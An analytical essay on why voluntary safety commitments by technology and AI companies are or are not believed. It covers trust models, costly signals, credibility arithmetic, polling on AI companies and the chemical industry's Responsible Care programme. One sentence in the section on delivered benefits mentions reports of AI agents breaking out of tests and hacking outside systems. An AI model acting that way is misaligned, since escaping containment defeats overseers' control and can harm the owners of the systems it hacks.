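# Public trust in technology companies that regulate themselves: when voluntary commitments are believed

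## What makes a company's promise about its own conduct believable

Self-regulation is an arrangement in which a company or an industry writes the rules for its own conduct, checks compliance with them, or both. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear plant operators, aircraft makers, online platforms and AI developers have all practised it in some form. In *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives*, a literature review for the British government, McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin (2019) use a scale of government involvement. At one end, officials and industry operate statutory regulation together. In the middle, an industry body holds delegated legal powers. At the other end, schemes have no backing in statute and almost no government role.

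A voluntary commitment is a public promise about future conduct that no law required the company to make. In 2023, the White House secured eight such commitments from 15 AI companies. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the companies promised to ensure that products were safe before release, secure their systems and earn public trust, and they intended to keep these commitments until regulation on the same issues took effect. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI and judged that the AI laboratories' voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design.

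Public trust is ordinary people's willingness to rely on a company's word when they cannot check it. Legal trust is the degree to which regulators, prosecutors and courts rely on a company's own checks and statements instead of imposing outside checks. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study of 23 schemes, describes a case of conditional legal trust. In 2010 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed a rule against "bill shock", the unexpectedly large phone bill. The wireless industry's trade association then revised its consumer code to give customers free usage alerts. The commission put its rule on hold, tracked compliance on a public website and kept the right to act if companies fell short.

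Discussions of corporate promises often confuse three separate questions: whether people believe a promise, whether the company keeps it, and whether keeping it makes anyone safer. The OECD recounts that British payday lenders adopted industry standards in 2012, but a government survey the next year found that they did not fully comply. A company can also keep its word without reducing any danger, if it promised only what it was already doing. People can also trust self-regulation more than its effect on safety justifies. In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, Andrew King, a management scholar who has studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, reports a concern among scholars that self-regulatory bodies "may gain undue credence with stakeholders and regulators".

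### Ability, benevolence and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) provides management research's most widely used account of why one party trusts another. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". It traces trust to the truster's general readiness to trust and to three perceived qualities of the other party. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so people can trust a company's engineering but not its handling of personal data. Benevolence is wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

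A company is consistent when its statements agree across time and audiences and its actions match its words. Consistency mainly helps people judge a company's integrity, which is where Mayer and colleagues place both the record of past actions and the match between words and deeds. Even a perfect record of kept promises is weak evidence that a company has the skill to contain a new hazard. Consistency isn't enough to show integrity either, since a company can be consistently selfish. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news. Nobody brings the boss bad news because everyone can predict the reaction.

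Mayer and colleagues built the model for two parties who know each other inside an organisation, such as an employee and a manager, so applying it to a company and the public is an extension. Their proposition that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before the truster has seen much evidence of goodwill, seems to carry over well. Most people never get past that stage with a reactor operator or an AI developer, so they have to judge the company by its record and what others report about it. The model also distinguishes trust from cooperation, because people will deal with a party they distrust if outside controls would punish deceit. A third-party audit, in which a body the company does not control checks its compliance, can therefore make the company safe to rely on without making anyone trust it.

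### Four ways of departing from a promise

Suppose a company promises that an outside laboratory will test every product before sale. It breaches the promise if it sells an untested product while the promise is in force. It revises the promise if it announces a change that applies from then on, such as having the laboratory test only its larger products from next March. Quiet dilution weakens the promise without an announcement, as when the company changes "every product" to "every major product" on its website, or keeps the wording but starts counting a paper review as a test. The company may also contradict itself by telling customers that testing is mandatory and telling investors that managers can waive it.

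Outsiders learn different things from these departures. A breach makes people doubt the company's integrity, or its ability if it tried and failed. An open revision keeps the company's words consistent with its actions, but it also shows that the company keeps its promises only while they suit it. Quiet dilution and divided messages are harder to spot, because an outsider has to compare two versions of a page, or a sales brochure with a statement to shareholders. Either can mislead people even when no sentence is false.

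### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that take no money or effort to send, bind nobody and are hard to verify. Such talk can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine an employer with one demanding job and one easy job, and an applicant who would be unhappy in the wrong one. She has no reason to lie about her ability, so the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and performance is hard to monitor, she will want that job and claim to be able whether or not she is, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

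Careless companies usually want the same reputation as careful ones, so both have reason to say they are careful. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to a statement of intent. A statement is "self-signaling" if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is "self-committing" if the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner" passes both tests when two friends want to eat together. A promise of expensive safety work fails both if customers cannot observe the work, because the company profits from their belief and saves money by skipping the work. Farrell and Rabin note that vague statements can still convey some information when interests conflict only in part, and that people lie less than game theory suggests they should.

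A costly signal is a statement or action that requires the sender to give something up. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist Fearon distinguished two kinds that state leaders use: sinking costs, as when a government mobilises troops, and tying hands, as when it makes a public threat that voters will punish it for abandoning. Later work added two more, and a 2023 brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI.

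| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only on going back on the promise | Public commitments to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Bit by bit in the future | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to offset them later | Investments in more interpretable AI models |

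Tying hands appeals to a sincere company because it expects never to face the penalty. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, and they never bluff with either, although Fearon noted that the reasoning that rules out bluffing does not seem to apply in every real case. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, tested the four kinds of signal in experiments and found that each can raise credibility when the costs are high. Reducible costs did so even when they were low. This research concerns states, whose governments may face voters if they break their word. A company has tied its hands only if customers, investors, a contract partner or a court will penalize it for breaking its promise.

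### When breaking the promise costs more than keeping it

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it would cost the promiser more than keeping it. For a company that weighs expected gains and losses, the condition is:

chance of detection × loss on detection > gain from breaking the promise

A company's promise is credible if the company expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it. In a hypothetical case, breaking a promise would gain a company 100 in saved costs and earlier sales, while being caught would cost it 200 in fines and lost customers. If the probability that outsiders detect the breach is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.3 × 200 = 60, which is less than the gain, so the promise is not credible. If an auditor raises that probability to 0.8, the expected loss becomes 160 and the promise is credible, even if the company's leaders are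 no more honest than before. With these numbers, the promise becomes credible once the probability of detection exceeds 0.5. A legislature could instead raise the penalty, but at a detection probability of 0.3, the total loss from being caught would have to exceed about 333.

The calculation can fail because the gain from breaking a promise can grow after the company makes it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine this problem for states, asking how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The penalty has to exceed what even an aggressive government would expect to gain by breaking its word. Otherwise such a government can pretend to be restrained until it has the advantage, and then renege. The same is true of a company whose product becomes far more valuable. If the gain in the example rises from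 100 to 500, the expected loss of 160 with an auditor is no longer enough to deter the company, and the loss on detection would have to exceed 625.

Patell and Guest add that intentions can change when people change their minds or new people take over. A founder may sincerely make a promise that a successor will regard as a mistake. Penalties and auditors can remain in place after the founder leaves, provided the successor cannot remove them.

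Whether a promise is believable also depends on how easily the company can revise it. Suppose a company's expected loss from a breach is 160, but it would lose only 20 in goodwill by announcing a weaker promise. It will revise the promise and never need to breach it. Anyone assessing a commitment therefore has to work out which way of escaping it would lose the company the least, and the terms on which the company may amend its own rules can matter more than the penalty for violating them.

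### What a kept promise reveals

The credibility condition assumes that every company decides what to do by calculating its own interest. Many people would rather know whether a particular company is sincere, and its record is evidence about that. The strength of this evidence depends on what an insincere company would have done. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much the record should change a person's belief.

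In a simple example, people think there is a 50% chance that a company is sincere and a 50% chance that it is an opportunist. Sincere companies keep their promises 95% of the time, missing a few by accident. This promise is easy to keep, so opportunists keep it 60% of the time. The chance that the company is sincere and keeps the promise is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, and the chance that it is an opportunist and keeps it is 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30. After a kept promise, belief in the company's sincerity rises 11 points to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.30), or about 61%. After a broken one, it falls 39 points to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.20), or about 11%.

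If keeping a promise requires a large sacrifice and opportunists do it only 10% of the time, a kept promise raises belief in the company to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.05), or about 90%. A company would have to keep five easy promises in a row to reach the same level, and breaking one after that would lower belief to about 55%.

That count of five favors the company, because the kept promises may not be separate pieces of evidence. A company willing to break an important promise when it would gain from doing so could deliberately keep all the easy ones first, so that people would believe it. A long record of keeping small promises is therefore weak evidence that a company will keep a large one.

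### Why one firm's conduct affects its rivals

Outsiders often cannot tell the firms in an industry apart. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), collect evidence of this from share prices. When one drug company recalled a product, a portfolio of 50 rival firms fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shares lost more than those of the company that made the recall. Firms in the same industry make similar things in similar ways, so outsiders treat one firm's accident as news about all of them, and regulators often respond with a single rule for the whole industry.

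*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) treats this shared reputation as a commons, like a fishery that every boat can use. Firms have a motive to regulate themselves collectively, but each also has a motive to free ride by leaving the work to others. Suppose there are ten equal firms, and every 10 that one of them spends on safety adds 30 to the value of the industry's reputation, of which each firm receives 3. If all ten spend 10, each receives 30, for a net gain of 20. If one firm spends nothing while the other nine spend 10 each, it gains 27.

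Besides free riders, which stay outside the programme, there is a problem of adverse selection among the firms that join. Membership signals good conduct and gives some protection in court, and those benefits are worth most to firms with a bad record. If nobody screens the applicants, the programme attracts the firms that least deserve to be members. Members also have less reason to keep investing once they have joined, which economists call moral hazard.

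Lenox considers expulsion the most workable remedy, which requires the programme to monitor its members and have a procedure for removing them. The evidence is a comparison of four trade association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American firms. Firms that polluted more tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members, but a comparison of only four programmes is suggestive at best. Expulsion also does nothing about firms that never joined, and antitrust law stops members from retaliating against those firms.

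Lenox argues that such programmes survive despite all this because large firms with most of their business in the industry have enough at stake to make up for firms that contribute less. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, which follows chemical firms over ten years, likewise finds that firms took part more to maintain an institution that benefited the whole industry than to gain rewards reserved for members.

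### Expertise and conflict of interest

The main argument for self-regulation is that companies know their technology better than officials do and can change their rules faster. The OECD considers this argument strongest in new fields, where existing regulation may not cover the products. Industry schemes can also apply across borders and cover matters such as advertising, where free-speech rights limit what a government may order.

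However, a company that regulates itself has a conflict of interest, because it pays to comply with the rules it writes and suffers if its own checks find a violation. McEntaggart and colleagues reviewed about 100 sources and found that industry involvement brings useful expertise, but that standards tend to be lower where companies have a lot of influence over them. Studies of food and alcohol marketing in several countries reached that result. Low standards may sometimes be worth accepting, since small improvements by many firms can add up to more than large improvements by a few. This argument is weaker where one firm's failure could cause a disaster.

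Neither side has strong evidence. The OECD's 23 cases leave out areas where self-regulation failed, and nobody had independently evaluated most of them. Much of the research that McEntaggart and colleagues reviewed relies on firms' own accounts of their motives, and they found only one experimental study. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King says an effective programme most needs a direct sanction for non-compliance, followed by clear and impartial evaluation, often by third parties. The threat of legislation can supply some of the pressure that an industry body lacks, though McEntaggart and colleagues report that surveillance and monitoring may improve results more.

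## How people respond when companies keep or break promises

Most Americans have little confidence that companies will handle AI responsibly. In February, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence, 25% had some, and 59% had not too much or none, the same share as in August 2024.

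Answers have changed more on Gallup's yearly question about how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In 2023, 21% answered "a lot" or "some". The share rose to 31% among 3,007 adults in May 2025, according to *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025). It then fell to 27%, according to *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and among adults under 30 it fell from 30% to 20% in a year. "Businesses" could mean a bank that runs a chatbot as well as the laboratory that built it, so Gallup's trend is only a rough guide to trust in AI developers.

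People judge the individuals in charge more harshly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 74% of adults had "not so much" trust or none at all in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents a May survey of 1,048 adults by the polling firm Morning Consult. Only 12% agreed that AI companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. However, only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% endorsed neither statement.

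### Technology, companies and government

A person can think a company is honest and still doubt that anyone can control what it builds, so surveys need to ask about distrust of the technology separately. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI itself. In Morning Consult's surveys, the share who did not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.

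People do not have much confidence in the government either. In the same AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither political party to do a good job on AI. Whether people trust companies or officials less depends on the question. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports answers from 2,980 adults about data centres. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, more than 1,600 adults compared the government with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

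| Survey (2026) | Subject of the question | Companies | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | Companies developing and using AI responsibly; government regulating it effectively | 59% have little or no confidence | 67% have little or no confidence |
| Laughlin, May | Using AI responsibly (share who trust minus share who do not) | −14 for AI companies | −28 for the federal government |
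| Verasight, June | Judging whether an AI model is safe | Half as many trust Anthropic as trust the government | Twice as many trust it as trust Anthropic |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, October | Acting in society's best interest on data centres | 71% do not trust big tech at all | 59% do not trust it at all |

Pew's question about companies concerns responsible conduct, while its question about government concerns effectiveness, which is closer to ability. Someone who thinks officials are slow and poorly informed may still prefer them to a company as the judge of that company's product. Verasight's question, reproduced in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), also forced a choice by beginning "If you had to pick". At the time, the company in the question was in a public dispute with the government over a new model's safety.

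Distrust is much weaker in many other countries. The public relations firm Edelman surveyed 33,938 people in 28 countries in October and November 2025 for its yearly Trust Barometer (Edelman, 2026). *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust in technology companies fell by 3 points worldwide and was about 30 points lower in the US than in China. The gap was wider for AI companies. Jones cautions that China's tight control of information and limits on the free press may inflate the trust people there express.

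Laughlin compares trust in ChatGPT across 28 countries by subtracting the share of people who distrust it from the share who trust it. The score was 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India, 56 in Brazil, 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. Over the year to April 2026, it fell in the United States, Canada and Australia and rose in the other countries for which Laughlin gives a trend. People may like ChatGPT without having any view of its maker, OpenAI, or of the company's safety promises.

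### Who the public wants to check AI companies

Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* describes an online poll of 1,000 US adults on 18 August 2026. When asked who should monitor AI safety, 23% chose a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, 18% an industry coalition and 13% an international board of industry experts, while 20% were not sure. Just Capital attributes the 23% to daily AI users but also says 29% of daily users chose the industry coalition, so the 23% probably describes all respondents. The sample was not random, so the poll has no margin of error.

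Other pollsters offered different options and got different favourites. In *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Navigator Research let people pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts came first (48%), ahead of a new federal agency (33%) and AI companies (21%). In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) gave 2,000 US adults six options for managing powerful AI systems, including the US government, a private company and no oversight at all. Respondents preferred multinational and public-private partnerships, though they also rated US dominance in AI as very important.

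People seem more certain that someone outside the companies should check them than about who that should be. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. British opinion looks similar. TechRound reports that 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers in polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation.

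### Why low trust may have little to do with broken promises

Most people don't know AI companies well enough for these figures to reflect a judgment on promises the companies have broken. In Laughlin's figures for March and April 2026, 73% of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic and 44% had none of OpenAI. People with no opinion of Anthropic are unlikely to think less of it for revising its pause commitment.

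General distrust of institutions could explain much of the result. Americans in the Morning Consult survey trusted themselves, their families and their friends to use AI responsibly, but on balance they distrusted every organisation on the list, including schools, hospitals and their own employers. Ngaire Woods, dean of Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government, argued in The Manila Times in 2026 that attitudes to AI follow confidence in the institutions that develop and regulate it. Woods noted that people in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden are far more excited about AI than Americans are, and that at least half of people there trust their government to do what is right, against 39% of Americans. Sweden fits this account poorly, though, because ChatGPT's net trust score is lower there (10.5) than in the United States (18).

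Fear of what AI will do is another possible explanation. Laughlin lists 16 criticisms of AI companies, and respondents most often agreed that the companies' products spread misinformation (39%) and threaten jobs (38%). None of the 16 concerned a broken promise, so the survey can't show how many people hold that grievance. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in the same year that their trust in businesses fell by 10 points. Worry about work may have reduced their trust, but two trends in one age group can't establish that.

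General distrust of companies cannot fully explain distrust of AI, which ranks tenth for distrust among the 198 product categories that Morning Consult tracks, after adjusting for how many people know the brands. The effects of general distrust and broken promises are also hard to separate, because outsiders often blame a whole industry for one firm's failure, as the share-price evidence on product recalls suggests. Distrust caused by a promise that a social media company broke years ago could now look like general suspicion of technology firms. To isolate the effect of one broken promise, a pollster would have to question the same people before and after it, or tell a random half of a sample about it and compare the two groups.

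### Experiments on deception, apology and hypocrisy

Researchers have used invented partners and companies to study how people respond to kept and broken promises in the laboratory. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow had participants play repeated rounds of a trust game. A participant could keep a sum of money or pass it to a partner. Money passed on was tripled, and the partner then returned a share or kept everything. The researchers scripted the partner to behave selfishly at first and fairly later. The partner also sent some participants false messages about what it would do.

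In one experiment, participants whose partner had only acted selfishly came to trust the partner again after a run of fair moves. Those whom the partner had also deceived never fully recovered their trust, even after an apology, a new promise and the same run of fair moves. A promise to behave better sped up recovery, but it helped less after a deception. If companies are similar, one that skips a safety test it had promised will do itself more lasting damage than one that skips the same test without having promised it. The comparison is limited because the players saw every move their partner made, while the public sees very little of what a company does. The experiment also did not test what happens when a partner announces beforehand that it will return less from now on.

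Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, compared apology and denial as ways to repair trust after an accusation. Students watched a recorded job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in a previous job. The accountant had either not known the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence, or filed the return incorrectly on purpose to please a client, a failure of integrity. The accountant then either apologised or denied responsibility. An apology repaired trust better after the failure of competence, and a denial repaired it better after the failure of integrity.

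The usual explanation is that people judge failures of competence and honesty differently. Competent people sometimes make mistakes, so one mistake reveals little about ability. But people expect an honest person never to cheat, so they take an admission of one dishonest act as proof of dishonesty. This gives a company accused of breaking a promise a reason to deny it, or to describe the breach as a mistake. Denial is risky, however, if evidence of guilt might emerge later. When Kim and colleagues revealed such evidence, an accountant who had apologised kept more trust than one who had denied wrongdoing. A company that expects an investigation to find its internal emails should therefore be more willing to apologise.

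In *Corporate Hypocrisy* (Wagner, Lutz and Weitz, 2009), participants read a retailer's statement about its social responsibility and a report of conduct that contradicted it. They judged the retailer more hypocritical when the statement came before the conduct than when it came afterwards as a response. Perceived hypocrisy lowered their opinion of the company and of its social responsibility, so the retailer could end up worse off for making the statement than if it had said nothing.

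A promise is credible partly because the company would suffer if caught breaking it, and customers' anger at hypocrisy can therefore be part of that harm. But Wagner and colleagues found that when a company's policy statement came first, people perceived less hypocrisy if the statement was abstract than if it was concrete. Warning people in advance that the company might fall short also reduced perceived hypocrisy. A company that fears being called hypocritical thus has a reason to promise to "take safety seriously" instead of promising a particular test by a particular date, although only the second promise gives outsiders much to check.

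### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The best-known account of how good and bad news affect trust is the psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993). Slovic asked 103 college students to imagine 45 news events about a nuclear power plant in their community and rate how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news generally moved their ratings much more than good news. Slovic argued that damaging events are more visible than uneventful safe operation and carry more weight, and that people find sources of bad news more credible. He also argued that distrust reinforces itself, because people who distrust a company avoid dealing with it and never see evidence that might change their minds.

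Giving a board of local citizens legal authority to shut the plant down was the one good event that did have a strong effect on trust. Bayes' rule suggests that this is because the
commitment was hard to make. Breaking an easy promise changes belief much more than keeping it does, but for the hard promise in the earlier example the two effects are nearly equal. Keeping it raises belief by 40 points, and breaking it lowers belief by about 45. A badly run nuclear plant could also produce most kinds of good news for a while, but few managers with something to hide would let their neighbours close the plant.

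Later work found that the asymmetry also depends on what people already think. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, put similar questions about genetically modified food to 396 people in Britain. Bad news again had more effect than good news on average, but mainly among people in the middle. People with firm views for or against the technology mostly interpreted events in line with those views. AI companies may likewise find that committed critics discount their kept promises, while the many people with no opinion of Anthropic or OpenAI could react strongly to the first bad thing they hear.

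### The few experiments on AI companies

Few experiments have tested whether voluntary pledges raise trust in AI developers. The closest ones vary the description of a company rather than showing people a promise and then what the company did. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, recruited 600 people in Singapore in February 2024. After 13 practice descriptions, each person graded 27 descriptions of unnamed AI companies. Every description combined five features, each at one of three levels. The table shows how many points the middle and best levels of each feature added to the grade, compared with that feature's worst level.

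| Feature | Worst level | Middle level | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | No explanation of how the technology works | Selective explanations: +0.87 | Full explanations: +1.82 |
| Benevolence | No vision of benefits to society, ignores customer feedback | Has the vision, ignores feedback: +0.69 | Has the vision, uses feedback: +1.52 |
| Standards | The company's own | National: +0.47 | International: +0.62 |
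| Data quality | Little data, from public sources | Much data, from public sources: +0.43 | Little data, designed for the task: +0.02 (not significant) |
| Reliability | Works in standard settings | Also in some complex settings: +0.12 | Also in many complex settings: +0.14 |

A company that was worst on everything scored about 2.9, and full explanations alone raised that score by more than half. People rewarded explanations even though nothing in the description suggested that people would understand the explanations. They also preferred outside standards to a company's own, but cared little whether the outside standards were national or international.

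Transparency may not matter three times as much as outside standards, because the size of each effect depends on how bad the worst level sounds, and a company that follows its own standards sounds better than one that explains nothing. Prissé and colleagues also told participants as a fact that the company gave full explanations, whereas people have to decide whether to believe a real company that says it does. The team recruited participants through groups on the messaging service Telegram, so the sample probably had a higher share of students than the general population.

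In a survey experiment with 3,002 people, firms gained favour by having their AI systems audited, but they gained less when they carried out the audit themselves. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues ran experiments with 2,000 Americans and found that how officials conduct an election audit, including who does it, affects confidence much more than what the audit finds, unless it uncovers exceptionally large errors. That is encouraging for a company that fears a critical report, but it also means that a well-presented audit might reassure people more than its findings justify.

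### Better messages, outside checks or delivered benefits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in August 2026 that AI companies could win the public back only through results (quoted in Willison, 2026). He was responding to the view that AI leaders had turned people against AI by warning about its risks, and to suggestions that Anthropic should run an upbeat marketing campaign. He blamed decades of distrust in companies, governments and the technology industry. He wrote that people now hear the claim that AI will cure cancer as a cliché or as deception, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". He accepted that AI companies, including Anthropic, had not yet delivered on their big promises.

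The polling supports parts of this. In the Navigator Research survey, half of respondents named AI's effect on health and science as one of the two things that made them most hopeful. Warnings do not seem to be the main cause of distrust. In the Morning Consult survey, 20% saw a real risk that AI companies' products would end human civilisation, while 33% thought the companies dismissed or played down legitimate concerns. But those answers date from May. By late September, after reports of AI agents breaking out of tests and hacking outside systems, Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The questions differ too much to compare directly, but fear of the technology may have become more important since the spring.

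Vaccines are a difficult case for Amodei's argument. They have prevented disease for generations, yet Woods reports that the share of Americans who consider vaccination extremely important fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024. Woods attributes the decline mainly to lost trust in institutions, including a belief that drug companies put profit before safety and are not honest about side effects. If an AI company cured cancer, that would be strong evidence of its ability, and perhaps of its goodwill, but people still would not know whether it would report a dangerous test result. People can also use a product without trusting its maker. In Morning Consult's tracking, chatbot use rose from 31% of Americans in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, while average trust in the leading AI brands fell in the last six months of that period.

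Those who favour better communication think people do not yet understand what AI offers them. Richard Edelman (2025), who runs the public relations firm Edelman, blamed unease about jobs and "a lack of understanding of the benefits to the average consumer". The firm sells communication services, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. The Singapore experiment gives some support to better communication, though it did not test advertising. People there rewarded an explanation of how the technology works, together with a company that acts on feedback.

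Supporters of outside checks reply that people can't verify a safety claim from products or explanations. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, made this case in September 2026 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*. Anthropic and OpenAI had just committed to give outside evaluators the same access as employees and to let them publish their findings. Nguyen welcomed this but pointed out that AI companies often pay their reviewers and hire staff away from them. Nguyen wants the companies to fund evaluators through a separate nonprofit, and Congress to authorise a self-regulatory organisation that can set and enforce rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also favours third-party audits, and prefers private auditors to government ones because private auditors can pay higher salaries and expand faster.

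Most of the evidence that outside checks would restore trust comes from people saying what they want. In the Just Capital poll, 55% said they would trust AI models more if developers slowed down to evaluate each new model more carefully. But people often mispredict their own reactions, and nobody has yet tracked whether the public trusts an AI developer more after an independent evaluator publishes a report on it.

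## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In December 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killing at least 3,000 people and injuring some 200,000. The public soon held the disaster against other chemical companies too. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports US industry polls in which the share of people with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994) describes another American poll from 1990 in which only the tobacco industry rated lower.

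The programme began in Canada. In the early 1980s Dow Canada measured how opinion of the company changed with distance from its plants. According to *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004), people within six kilometres had their own view of Dow, while people further away judged it by their view of the whole industry. Running clean plants could do little for Dow's reputation unless other companies did the same. The Canadian trade association had written a one-page statement of principles in 1979, but several members balked at signing because their lawyers feared that a judge might hold them to it after an accident. After Bhopal the association made signing a condition of membership. Its American counterpart, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), adopted its own version in October 1989.

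### What members promised and who checked

American members accepted ten principles, such as giving priority to health, safety and the environment when planning new products, and reporting hazards promptly to officials and the public. Six codes then listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

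Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. Nash explains in *Industry Codes of Practice* that there was no deadline at first, and that only a consultant who added up the results knew how individual companies were doing. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never had. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

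The association tightened these arrangements slowly. From 1994 a member could invite a team of industry managers and outsiders to review its programme. The team checked whether the company had, for example, a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company decided who saw the report. About half the members had gone through a review by July 2000. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to put all the practices in place and began showing a committee the names of companies that lagged. Some reportedly resigned under the pressure.

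The chemical distributors' separate association went further. It made outside verification compulsory and expelled three companies in 1995, and later nine more, for refusing it. Nash attributes the difference to commercial pressure. Manufacturers were already auditing their distributors, each in its own way, and a single shared audit saved the distributors trouble. Even so, the association kept the names of the expelled companies secret.

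### Who joined, and whether they polluted less

American plants have had to report their toxic releases to the government since 1987. King and Lenox tested one of the programme's promises using the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants, which belonged to about 1,500 chemical firms. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants.

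Simply adding up pounds of pollution would have been misleading, since some chemicals are far more toxic than others and big plants emit more than small ones. King and Lenox therefore weighted 246 chemicals by how small a spill triggers a legal duty to report it. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. For each branch of the industry in each year, they then estimated how much a plant of a given size, measured by its number of employees, would normally emit:

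expected emissions = a + b × size + c × size²

A plant's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions, put on a standard scale. A positive score meant the plant emitted more than others of its size and type. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

Large firms, firms that concentrated on chemicals and firms whose names business students recognised were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. These are the firms with the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But firms that polluted more than expected were also more likely to join, a sign of adverse selection. King and Lenox caution that members may only have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more carefully. They also found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join or clean ones were leaving over time.

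Members then improved more slowly than non-members. In the main analysis, membership reduced a firm's yearly improvement by 0.045 points, or about 6% of the standard deviation between firms (0.80 points).

This result is uncertain because members may have differed from other firms in lasting ways that the data missed. King and Lenox therefore also ran an analysis that compares each firm with itself over time. In that analysis, only firms that joined or left during the period provide evidence about the effect of membership, and there were few of them. The estimated effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant. As a result, King and Lenox were more confident that membership had not sped up improvement than that it had slowed it down.

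The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned the attention of campaigners and other outsiders towards the firms that had not joined.

Their main explanation is opportunism. Membership offered some protection in court and made companies look alike, so outsiders had more trouble picking out the worst. King and Lenox add that a chemical company's pollution hurts its fellow members only if people hear about it and think worse of the industry, whereas overfishing leaves fishermen with fewer fish to catch. A trade association can therefore serve its members by improving public perception without reducing pollution. King and Lenox suggest that such programmes may need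 penalties from well-informed outsiders, like the government regulator that backed peer inspection in the nuclear industry.

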